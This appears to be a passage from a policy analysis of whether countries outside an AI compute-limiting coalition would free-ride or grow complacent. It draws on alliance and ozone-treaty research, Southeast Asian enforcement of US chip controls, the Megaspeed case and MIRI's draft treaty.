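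Larger effects can also easily hide one of this size. If a country's allies all raised spending by 12%, the estimate implies it would eventually spend 2.5% to 3.7% less than it otherwise would. Total NATO spending grew by 12% in real terms between 2014 and 2022, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*. Over the same years, spending by Canada and the European allies rose by 33%. Russia had annexed Crimea at the start of that period, and its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought a faster rise. Three members met the guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence in 2014, seven did in 2022 and 23 in 2024, and NATO expected all 32 to meet it in 2025 (Fox Business' *How much are NATO member countries spending on defense?*). Free-riding may have continued throughout, but fear of Russia and American pressure would have hidden it.

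### When allies spend less for other reasons

Beyond NATO, the evidence for free-riding by small states is weaker. According to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, the political scientist Josh Alley studied 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and measured each member's economic weight by its share of the alliance's GDP. He concluded that free-riding based on economic weight is unusual (Statecraft Lab, 2021). He suggests that security may not be much of a public good, or that allies bargain over who pays.

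E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* reviews earlier research, finds positive, negative and null results, and focuses mainly on bargaining. West Germany hosted about 250,000 American soldiers and was still one of NATO's biggest spenders, because it feared that they might leave. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Japan to build up their own defences, and had much more success with South Korea. It had as many troops in Japan as in South Korea, but only South Korea shared a border with its enemy.

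The review also points out that a powerful country sometimes prefers its allies to underspend, because an ally that can defend itself needs its protector less. The protector may accept low spending in return for military bases, a trade deal or a promise not to build nuclear weapons. Similarly, when a host country makes little effort on compute limits, the coalition's leading member may have agreed to this in exchange for something else.

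Cooperation can also make defence cheaper. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that countries in networks of defence agreements spend less, but attributes this more to efficiency than to free-riding. Similarly, if a coalition shared a chip-tracking tool with its neighbours, those neighbours might inspect better while spending less.

*The likelihood of local allies free-riding* (Elias, 2017) examines 144 requests for contributions that the United States made to its local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free-rode in 45% of cases, and whether they did so depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. Unlike spending totals, records of requests show what the larger ally wanted and whether it got it. But a government may fail to deliver because it is weak or disagrees with the request, so anyone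 collecting such records for chip controls should note the reasons it gave.

### Cuts in ozone-depleting gases

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases found in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country benefits when one cuts its emissions, so free-riding should have been severe. Many countries nevertheless made large cuts, and economists disagree about why.

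*The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994) tested whether governments had acted in their own interest while taking other countries' behaviour as given, which economists call Nash behaviour. Under that assumption, a country's cuts in ozone-depleting emissions should rise with its national income. The published version, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997), found that cuts in the late 1980s were nearly linear in income after allowing for differences in countries' preferences. It also found that freer countries cut more. The 1994 paper concluded that the treaty might be more symbolic than cooperative.

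The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that acting alone was worthwhile for some countries, including the United States. A country in that position will act whether or not others join it. People then credit the treaty with effort it did not cause, and an outsider may overestimate how much the treaty can achieve elsewhere.

The data behind Murdoch and Sandler's result are in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emissions figures were estimated rather than measured, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what governments reported to the UN Environment Programme. If the estimates relied on national income, a link between cuts and income would appear whatever governments had done. The reply, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defends the figures as the information policymakers had at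 the time. That defence is reasonable if the figures are used to study what governments believed about each other, but less convincing if they are used to measure what each government did.

An index of AI effort could easily repeat this mistake if analysts who lack data on a country's chips or inspectors estimate them from its GDP, then report that richer countries make more effort.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, reached the opposite conclusion to Murdoch and Sandler. They compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and found that the treaty had a real effect. Their result depends on an estimate of what emissions would have been without the treaty, which nobody could observe. The question remains unsettled, even though the treaty is one of the best documented in its field.

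*Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) tested whether countries' decisions to ratify the Montreal Protocol depended on each other, and rejected the hypothesis that they were free-riding. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so some may have ratified to protect their imports, which weakens this evidence. Countries outside today's AI declarations face no such penalty.

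The dates on which countries join a treaty can also be evidence of free-riding. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016) treats ratification as a game in which each government decides every year whether to join, while the benefit of membership slowly grows. Ratifications should bunch together if each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, and spread out if each new member makes it easier to stay out and benefit anyway. Wagner's method uses only the dates to estimate which of these happened. Because signatures are public even where budgets are secret, the method would suit a future compute agreement.

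Some countries may have produced more CFCs because they expected the Montreal Protocol. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found that strategic behaviour before the negotiations led to a net increase in world CFC production. A country that produces more before the talks can claim a higher baseline, so any percentage cut leaves it with a larger allowance. For lack of data, they modelled the world as two players, the United States and everyone else, so the result does not show which other countries did this. Governments that expect a cap on compute would have the same incentive to build data centres early. Such early expansion would make a before-and-after comparison overstate the agreement's effect, though it is neither complacency nor free-riding.

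Sandler and Murdoch found that countries behaved differently under the Helsinki Protocol, which limits sulphur emissions in Europe, than they did when cutting CFCs. Sulphur falls to earth unevenly, so a country's cuts protect itself and certain neighbours more than others. Much of what a country outside the AI limits can do is more like cutting sulphur than cutting CFCs, so it could change how much it does to protect itself without changing how strictly it checks re-exported chips.

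### Why self-enforcing agreements stay small

No world government can force a country to stay in a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett and others therefore asked in the early 1990s which agreements would survive if every country could leave when it liked. Let M(k) be what each member gains when k countries have joined, and O(k) what each outsider gains. An agreement with k members is stable if

M(k) ≥ O(k − 1) and O(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

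The first condition means that no member would gain by leaving, and the second that no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of effort by any of them is worth 1 to each of the ten, and a country that makes e units loses e²/2. A country acting alone makes one unit, because it would lose more from a second than it would gain. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to each other, so if k countries join, each member makes k units.

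| Members | Total effort | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

An agreement among three countries is barely stable. A member that left would get a net benefit of 11.5, the same as it gets by staying. A fourth country would not join, because it would get 14 as a member and already gets 15.5 outside. With three members, the ten countries together achieve only about 12% of the extra net benefit that full cooperation would bring. Other assumptions about costs and benefits allow larger agreements, but Barrett concluded that a large agreement tends to hold only when it adds little to what countries would have done anyway.

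In this example all the outsiders free-ride, but the agreement doesn't make any of them do less. Each makes one unit of effort whether the agreement has no members or nine, because a unit is always worth 1 to that outsider. Outsiders cut back only if each extra unit is worth less when others are already doing a lot, as in the effort model. A coalition that wants to know whether its controls are causing harm should therefore check whether those controls replace outsiders' efforts.

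The small number also depends on the assumption that countries' efforts add up. Suppose instead that each of the ten countries must give up 1 to close its own smuggling route, and each gains 5 if all ten routes are closed but nothing otherwise. An agreement of ten is now stable, since a country that left would save 1 and lose 5. But if one country stays out for some other reason, the other nine each give up 1 for nothing and should stop too, so the danger is that one outsider's inaction ends the members' efforts.

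In laboratory games such as Harrison and Hirshleifer's, the experimenter sets what each player gains, whereas researchers who study real budgets have to guess at each country's interests. But a game in which players know exactly what is at stake can test only for free-riding, not for complacency, because the players cannot underestimate the stakes.

### Free-riding or domestic politics?

In 2020, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that domestic conflict over who pays, rather than free-riding, explains why governments do so little about climate change. A carbon tax costs coal companies and their workers a lot, and its opponents may defeat it at home whatever other countries do. A government that lost such a fight would look like a free-rider to foreigners, even if it had never considered relying on their emissions cuts.

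The same could be true of compute. Data centre owners would immediately bear the cost of a rule that made them check their foreign customers, while most of the people it protects would never hear of it. If domestic conflict is the main cause, a government's effort should change when an election or a lawsuit weakens the data centre owners, but not when the country's chip supplier joins an agreement.

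Governments that don't respond to each other may still be free-riding. In the ten-country example, every outsider free-rides and none responds to the size of the agreement. A lack of response is evidence against the claim that an agreement makes outsiders do less, but it is consistent with both free-riding and domestic conflict.

The two explanations can also work together. Data centre owners who oppose a new rule can argue that Washington already has the problem under control, and a minister who wants to avoid a fight may agree. In that case the coalition's controls do reduce the outside country's effort, but only because someone in that country wanted it reduced. This is one more reason to read the records of industry consultations along with the risk register.

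Domestic politics may also explain why governments sign so many weak treaties. Battaglini and Harstad (2016) point out in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* that democratic countries have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, most without effective monitoring or enforcement, and they regard this as hard to explain with standard economic models. Barrett's condition explains why ambitious agreements have few members, but not why governments sign so many weak ones. One plausible reason is that signing pleases voters and costs industry little. If so, an outside country that relaxes because others have signed a declaration on AI may be relying on a text that its signatories never expected to act on.

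### From emissions and armies to chips

Emissions of greenhouse gases and CFCs add up, so if countries responsible for half of them stop emitting, the total falls by half, whichever countries they are. Serious harm from AI, by contrast, could come from a single actor, which needs only one source of chips. As an illustration with invented figures, a buyer who can try ten independent smuggling routes, each with a 30% chance of success, has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least one.

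| Routes still open | Chance that the buyer succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 0% |

Closing the first five routes lowers the chance by 14 percentage points, and closing the last one lowers it by 30. An outside country reasoning from climate policy would conclude that half the problem was solved once half the countries had acted. It would also think its own contribution trivial, when it could be the most valuable one left. In NATO, the United States could offset Danish defence cuts by spending slightly more, but it can't close another country's ports to smugglers.

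The additive model fits better where the danger depends on the world's total compute, or on how many people are looking for flaws in widely used software. In these cases, a small country's effort matters roughly in proportion to its size, and the alliance findings are a fair guide to how much it will leave to others.

Effort on AI could fall much faster than the NATO studies suggest, so their numbers should not be applied to compute. A defence budget pays for soldiers and bases that a government cannot quickly get rid of, which is probably why allies take 15 years to adjust. A chip-tracking unit may have 20 staff, and a minister could close it in a single budget. Effort on AI could also recover faster after a scare.

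Distance from the enemy is unlikely to matter as it did in the Cold War. An attack through a computer network can reach Lisbon as easily as Oslo, so no group of countries has the kind of exposure that made Norway and West Germany respond to Soviet military spending. The nearest equivalent may be having already been attacked. If so, governments whose own systems AI agents have breached should be slower to rely on others than governments whose systems have not been breached.

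The alliance studies infer motives from budgets, so they can't separate complacency from free-riding. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that the two are connected. They thought small countries were drawn to neutralist or pacifist ideas partly because even large sacrifices on their part would hardly affect the global balance. If officials in a small country come to think AI is safe because they could do little if it weren't, a survey would classify them as complacent, but correcting their estimate of the risk might change nothing until they also had something useful to do.

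## How third countries have acted under US chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and other governments have had to decide how much to cooperate. Their choices are imperfect evidence of how countries outside a compute agreement would behave.

The controls are US policy towards a rival, and a government that trades with both countries may want to stay out of the contest, however worried it is about AI. Seer and Tseng's *Courting the “compute neutrals”* uses the quoted term for the states of Southeast Asia.

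The controls also had a large gap until November 2026, because Chinese companies could legally rent abroad the chips they could not import. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have left this gap open on purpose, because it let American officials see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept business for American cloud providers and preserved leverage for later. Since the United States also permitted these rentals, a host government's inaction in those years is weak evidence of complacency or free-riding.

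### How much compute is involved

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated in October 2026 that China had the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. The institute estimated that about 1 million, or 22%, were rented abroad, and projected that this would rise to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million, or 32%, by the end of 2027. Business Standard gives similar shares, a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Neither report explains how the institute estimated each category.

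ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a separate model and gets similar results for now, estimating that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. It puts their share at a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, in clusters that could train the most advanced models. But in April ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published that month, names rented compute and smuggling as the main reasons any total is uncertain.

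Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, about a third of China's compute at the time. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

Most of the compute that Chinese companies rent overseas is in a few places. The Institute for Progress forecast that Southeast Asia would have about 75% of China's overseas compute by the end of 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026). Epoch AI tracks overseas sites that appear to have Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk calculates that three of them, in the Malaysian state of Johor, hold about 94% of the tracked compute. Smaller sites are harder to track, so their true share is probably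 lower. Even so, the Malaysian government could regulate much of the trade by itself.

Host countries' actions could make a real difference to how fast Chinese AI advances. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the new US rule blocks would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that someone familiar with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expected the gap between the company's major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute.

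### Singapore

Singapore has said that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It also says that it acts firmly against companies and individuals who break its own laws or commit fraud, according to HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*.

Singapore's prosecutors have pursued cases of deception. By March 2025 police had arrested two Singaporeans and a Chinese national on suspicion of fraud in the supply of Dell and Supermicro servers, which police suspected had been shipped on from Malaysia, their declared destination (BIN.ua's *ЗМІ*). By November 2026 the case involved five people and six companies. The latest defendant, a company executive, faces 41 charges over the purchase of 917 servers between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege that his companies had reason to believe the servers were linked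 to the seller's criminal activity (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

This approach helps Washington more than Singapore's stated position suggests. US rules require sellers to ask where their chips are going, and a buyer who lies may commit fraud under Singaporean law. But a buyer who tells the truth, or whose seller doesn't ask, may commit no offence in Singapore.

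Inspecting cargo would also miss a good deal. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but analysts put actual deliveries there at under 2% of sales. A company can order from an office in Singapore and take delivery elsewhere, so the difference doesn't prove smuggling, but it does mean officials need to know who is behind the buyer. For RSIS (2026), too, the main question in Singapore is whether a firm's headquarters, capital structure and compliance staff there reflect real independence.

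When the United States extended its controls to rented compute on 16 November 2026, Singapore's ministries did not object in public. According to Mediafax, they said they were studying the rule, working with affected firms and talking to American officials about trusted access for Singaporean companies.

### Malaysia

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin, including chips that are only passing through the country. It does not require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to disclose their users. Industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia went further than Malaysian law by requiring its cloud partners to provide some information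 about customers and to cap Chinese business at 49%.

The permit rule does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes how the Chinese company ByteDance arranged to use advanced chips there.

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a plan to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He also said that some tenants had rented space in data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them (The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026)). Electricity use could reveal a site that imports far more chips than it runs, but it cannot give an accurate count of the chips. Johari did not say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect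 the sites.

He narrowed the plan 12 days later. Operators will have to declare only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The ministry still had no details of operators' customers in China, and the government expected to bring a data centre bill to parliament in 2027. An analyst at MBSB Research thought the lack of data was understandable, because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Companies that provide only the building, power and cooling may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

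The narrower plan suggests that officials mainly want to comply with American law. A government that wanted to know how much dangerous AI its data centres could support would also count Chinese-made chips.

### The Megaspeed affair

The three governments' conduct is easiest to compare in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company with a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix. US authorities suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get advanced Nvidia chips. They have disclosed no charges, and Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under US export law extremely seriously.

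| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Megaspeed's assets rise from $33m to $3bn, and the US Commerce Department begins to investigate it |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed, and US officials and Singaporean police inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
| October 2025 | The New York Times publishes allegations, and Singapore's police say they are investigating possible breaches of domestic law |
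| 10 November 2026 | Johari says that Speedmatrix is not under investigation |
| 13 November 2026 | Malaysia's trade ministry says it is checking with customs whether Speedmatrix re-exported chips |
| 16 November 2026 | US departments confirm a criminal investigation into Megaspeed |
| 24 November 2026 | Washington puts Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and Malaysia says it will advise data centres not to serve them |

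The US began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024, according to Mint.

The press often conflates two allegations. Shilov reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had allegedly either made its chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China (*Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Sending the chips to China would break American rules, and since July 2025 sending them out of Malaysia without a permit would break Malaysian ones. Renting them out in Malaysia broke neither country's rules. Johari said that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix and that, if it bought chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). He was probably right about rentals, but that was no reason not to check whether the chips had left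 the country, and his ministry started checking the next day.

After the US blacklisted seven companies, Malaysia's investment agency planned to tell every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, at a data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped to transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue".

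The US government was slow too, investigating for well over a year before it blacklisted Megaspeed. Singapore's authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in their own 2025 investigation. A Malaysian official could understandably, but wrongly, have taken the US government's silence to mean that the company was harmless.

### Thailand and the Kimi K3 claim

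In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with helping to divert servers worth at least $2.5bn to China through Southeast Asia. In May, Bloomberg identified the intermediary buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named Alibaba as one of the final customers. Alibaba denied having any business with OBON, which Reuters could not reach (The Standard's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*). Another Thai company, SiamAI, denied exporting AI servers to China (The Standard's *Thailand's SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China*).

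On 22 July 2026 the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot, which had just released Kimi K3, had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had accessed others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (The Straits Times, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). He offered no public evidence (Exame, *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções*, 2026). Moonshot had not responded by the next day (Hamit, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, 2026). It has since denied a separate accusation, that it improved K3 by training it on an American model's answers, but that denial doesn't address where it did the training.

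The claim became firmer as others repeated it. In November Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, citing the White House, told Hindustan Times that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had said only "likely", and had not tied the Thai servers to K3. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that Moonshot and three other Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family to which the GB300 belongs. If he is right, the claim is more plausible, but that doesn't show where the chips were. And if Moonshot did rent servers in Thailand, US rules at the time allowed it, so the rental is little evidence that Thai officials neglected anything.

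None of these accounts mentions Thai charges or a permit rule like Malaysia's. In late November the vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised closer checks on data centres that import advanced chips, and action if they re-export any, according to The Thaiger. By then the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was pausing server shipments to Thailand and three of its neighbours while it worked out how to comply with the new US rule.

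### The Emirates, India and Brazil

In 2024 the US government made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, in return for continued access to Nvidia chips and a $1.5bn investment from Microsoft, according to The Decoder. This shows that US pressure could change a company's behaviour, but not what the Emirati government would have done without it.

India and Brazil have faced fewer decisions so far. Fedasiuk said the question in India was whether its grid could support large data centres, and he had not seen much transshipment there. He was less sure why the US had put Brazil on its list of high-risk countries, but pointed to Brazil's growing computing capacity and looser rules on disclosing who operates a business.

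### Scoring Singapore and Malaysia

The evidence is good enough to score two of the scorecard's five tasks, each from 0 to 4 for law and for practice. The scores are as of late November 2026.

| Task | Singapore, law | Singapore, practice | Malaysia, law | Malaysia, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip imports and re-exports | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Data centres and their customers | 0–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

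Malaysia and Singapore both have binding rules on chips, but the rules have large gaps. Malaysia requires permits only for US-origin chips that leave the country, and Singapore's prosecutions depend on someone having lied. Singapore scores higher for practice because it has brought charges, while Malaysia had not yet established whether Speedmatrix re-exported anything.

On data centres, Malaysia gets 1 for law because its advice to avoid seven companies is only guidance. That score would rise to 2 if parliament passed the disclosure bill as Johari has described it. A score of 1 for practice seems fair because the ministry makes monitoring visits but doesn't know who the Chinese customers are. There are no reports of a rule in Singapore requiring data centres to identify their customers, and checking the statutes could narrow the range of its score for law. Singapore gets 1 for practice because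 of the joint inspection of Megaspeed.

These accounts give no basis for scoring security, testing or defence. Each could score anywhere from 0 to 4, so Singapore's total for practice lies between 3 and 15 out of 20 and Malaysia's between 2 and 14. These ranges overlap too much to rank the two countries.

The scores also need adjusting for each country's resources. Singapore has capable police and prosecutors, and could probably reach 3 or 4 on chips if it chose to enforce other countries' controls. Malaysia has 55 data centres operating and another 62 approved, and would need more inspectors and a new law to raise its score. Malaysia's score of 1 for checking customers is the most worrying in the table, whatever the reason for it, because so much of the rented compute is in Johor.

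### What explains their conduct

Singapore and Malaysia have added to their efforts since the controls began, though they might have done more without the controls. There is no unaffected country to compare them with, so the best evidence is when governments acted and what officials said about those actions.

The timing of these measures suggests US pressure, most clearly in Malaysia. The permit rule of July 2025 followed US demands to stem the flow of chips to China. The disclosure plan came within days of the Megaspeed scandal, and the warning about the seven companies came on the day the United States blacklisted them. Johari has said that companies wanting to stay in the market must follow US regulations. The United States has also threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

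However, an accusation from Washington also conveys information. Malaysian officials may have acted in November because they feared penalties, or because they had just learned that chips might be leaking. If they had just learned this, they had underestimated the leakage, which is at least close to complacency. One way to tell would be to check whether Malaysia also acted in any cases where American officials shared evidence privately and made no threat, which would suggest that information mattered.

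US pressure explains Singapore's actions less well. The Megaspeed inquiry followed a US senator's request for an American investigation, but prosecutors have pursued the server fraud case since early 2025 and were still adding charges in November 2026. They may have wanted to protect Singapore's reputation as a place to do business. The explanation that officials reject the controls fits Singapore only in part, because its police joined American officials in inspecting a company.

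Malaysia introduced permits for chips leaving the country 16 months before it announced any plan for disclosure. Income from hosting would explain this order. The permits cost local data centres almost nothing and even help to keep chips there to earn rent, while checks on customers could lose them half their business. The sums are large. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). In Thailand, the Board of Investment approved three projects worth a combined 913bn baht in May alone. But Washington acted in the same order as Malaysia, restricting exports years before rentals.

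The controls created some of this income. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the two companies moved more training to Southeast Asia after April 2025, when Washington tightened its limits on a chip designed for China. Stricter checks then cost the host country more, because it has more customers to lose. In the effort model's invented example, doubling the cost of each unit of effort at a risk of 10% lowers the best level of effort by about a fifth, from 6.4 units to 5.1. The government would do less because of the controls, even if it judged the danger correctly and didn't rely on other countries to act.

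A host country that fears losing Nvidia chips altogether also has a commercial reason to check its Chinese customers. American companies are Malaysia's largest foreign investors, and analysts expect data centres with American customers to do well under the new rule, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

Malaysia's record is probably partly due to limited resources. The ministry had no customer data, and no law required operators to provide it. In October 2025, an American senator urged the Trump administration to help Malaysia crack down on smuggling networks. But Malaysia had years to write a disclosure law, and could have done so without foreign help.

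None of the officials quoted in these accounts says that Washington had the problem under control, or that the controls had made AI less dangerous. Johari came closest on 10 November, when he said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also said that Malaysia had received no formal request and would collaborate. Both men treated finding smugglers as someone else's job, with Malaysia helping when asked. That could be complacency, if they assumed that the Americans would notice any serious smuggling, or free-riding, if they knew that the Americans might not. They may also simply have thought that the US should enforce its own rules.

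Officials rarely mention the danger from AI when they discuss chips. Anwar said, "Ours is a trading nation, we welcome investments." Kirida said that Thailand would have to talk to the United States "to make sure that the chips are coming". They may well have views on the danger that they had no reason to share with a reporter asking about trade. Only asking them directly would show whether the controls had changed their minds about it.

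## What a coalition can do about countries outside it

Malaysia and Thailand were responding to one country's rules. A coalition of states that limited compute would have more to offer or withhold than a single country does. It could inform countries outside it, reward them for joining, penalise them for staying out, or publicly rate them. No such coalition exists, so the evidence on these tools comes from draft agreements, economic models and older treaties.

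### Telling outsiders what the controls miss

Sharing information is the cheapest tool, and the one best suited to countering complacency. With every limit, a coalition could publish a list of what the limit does not cover, such as unmonitored chips, countries that have not joined and models that anyone can download. It could also estimate when better algorithms will make the limit too loose. In private, it could brief outside governments on smuggling networks and suspect companies.

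In the effort model's invented example, officials who estimate a 10% risk at only 2% spend $322m when they should spend $644m. If a briefing persuaded them to raise their estimate to about 4.5%, halfway on the logarithmic scale, they would spend about $483m, closing half the shortfall. An outsider that accepts the evidence, has the means to act and still does nothing is probably free-riding.

The Megaspeed affair suggests that staying silent can give a country outside the coalition an excuse not to investigate. An early American briefing may or may not have changed Malaysia's conduct, but Malaysia could not then have said that no foreign authority had asked for an investigation.

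Publishing gaps in the controls also helps smugglers, so the coalition would have to share the details only with governments. Countries outside the coalition may still doubt what it tells them. When the White House said that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand, it offered no public evidence, and Thai officials could reasonably have wondered whether the claim served American companies. An assessment signed by both American and Chinese experts would be harder to dismiss, because the two countries seldom gain from the same exaggeration.

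### Benefits that outsiders can't have

MIRI wants countries to benefit from joining its proposed agreement. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. The founders would do much of the monitoring in the early years, when it is most expensive. Under the draft treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), only the members of the governing council, at first the United States and China, pay into the regular budget.

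A coalition can discourage free-riding by offering supervised compute only to countries that join. It can also give technical help to countries that lack the means to act. Such help lowers their costs, so a government may do more while spending less, and an analyst who looked only at its budget would wrongly conclude that the help had made it complacent.

Such benefits can easily end up rewarding governments just for signing. A government might join to get computing power and leave its customs service unchanged, unless the coalition makes the benefit depend on what the government does after joining. Pax Silica's members face no such condition. The benefit is also worth less if outsiders can get it anyway. Under the MIRI draft, companies in non-party states could still rent monitored computing power in party states, although Scher and colleagues say that the coalition could end this. And if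 the coalition rewards the countries that hold out longest, others will learn to hold out.

### Making it costly to stay outside

Denying chips to outsiders has an advantage over the other penalties because it reduces the danger even if the outside government never changes its behaviour. If the chips never reach the country, it doesn't matter whether its customs service would have let them through. MIRI adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's existing stock should lose its value over time.

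MIRI also proposes that members ban AI services from non-party countries, whose companies could otherwise undercut companies in member countries. Broader economic sanctions would follow if these measures failed.

All these penalties can deter free-riding, because they make a government lose more by doing little. Similarly, the study of American requests to wartime allies found that whether allies free-rode depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. A complacent government may also respond, but only on the tasks that the coalition checks, and it may stop once the penalty ends. Where officials lack inspectors, penalties take money from a state that already has too little. Officials who think the controls are illegitimate may look for another supplier, and Chinese chipmakers would be the obvious choice if China stayed outside the coalition.

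### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues of MIRI's technical governance team is the strictest of the proposals. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an older model that uses more than 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The 10^24 ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Parties would have 120 days to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared facilities.

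Parties would by default refuse to export AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-parties. Non-parties would need authorisation even for ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including smartphone processors. Parties and their citizens could not fund, host, teach or otherwise assist forbidden research anywhere. MIRI says researchers who evade the ban by moving to a non-party state should know they risk arrest. It also proposes paying former AI developers to take up safer work.

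Under the draft, any party could take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the project is in a member state. It presumes that a developer who breaks the training limits without permission has this aim. Except in emergencies, parties would first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. They would have to say publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop.

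None of these measures punishes a government merely for doing too little. The draft's test for Protective Actions is not met when a customs service ignores chip smugglers, but it is met when a company uses the smuggled chips to train a forbidden model. The attack would take place on the host country's soil, so its government has a strong reason to find out who uses its data centres. The draft encourages its own members to gather intelligence on non-parties but does not require it, so they could free-ride on each other's monitoring.

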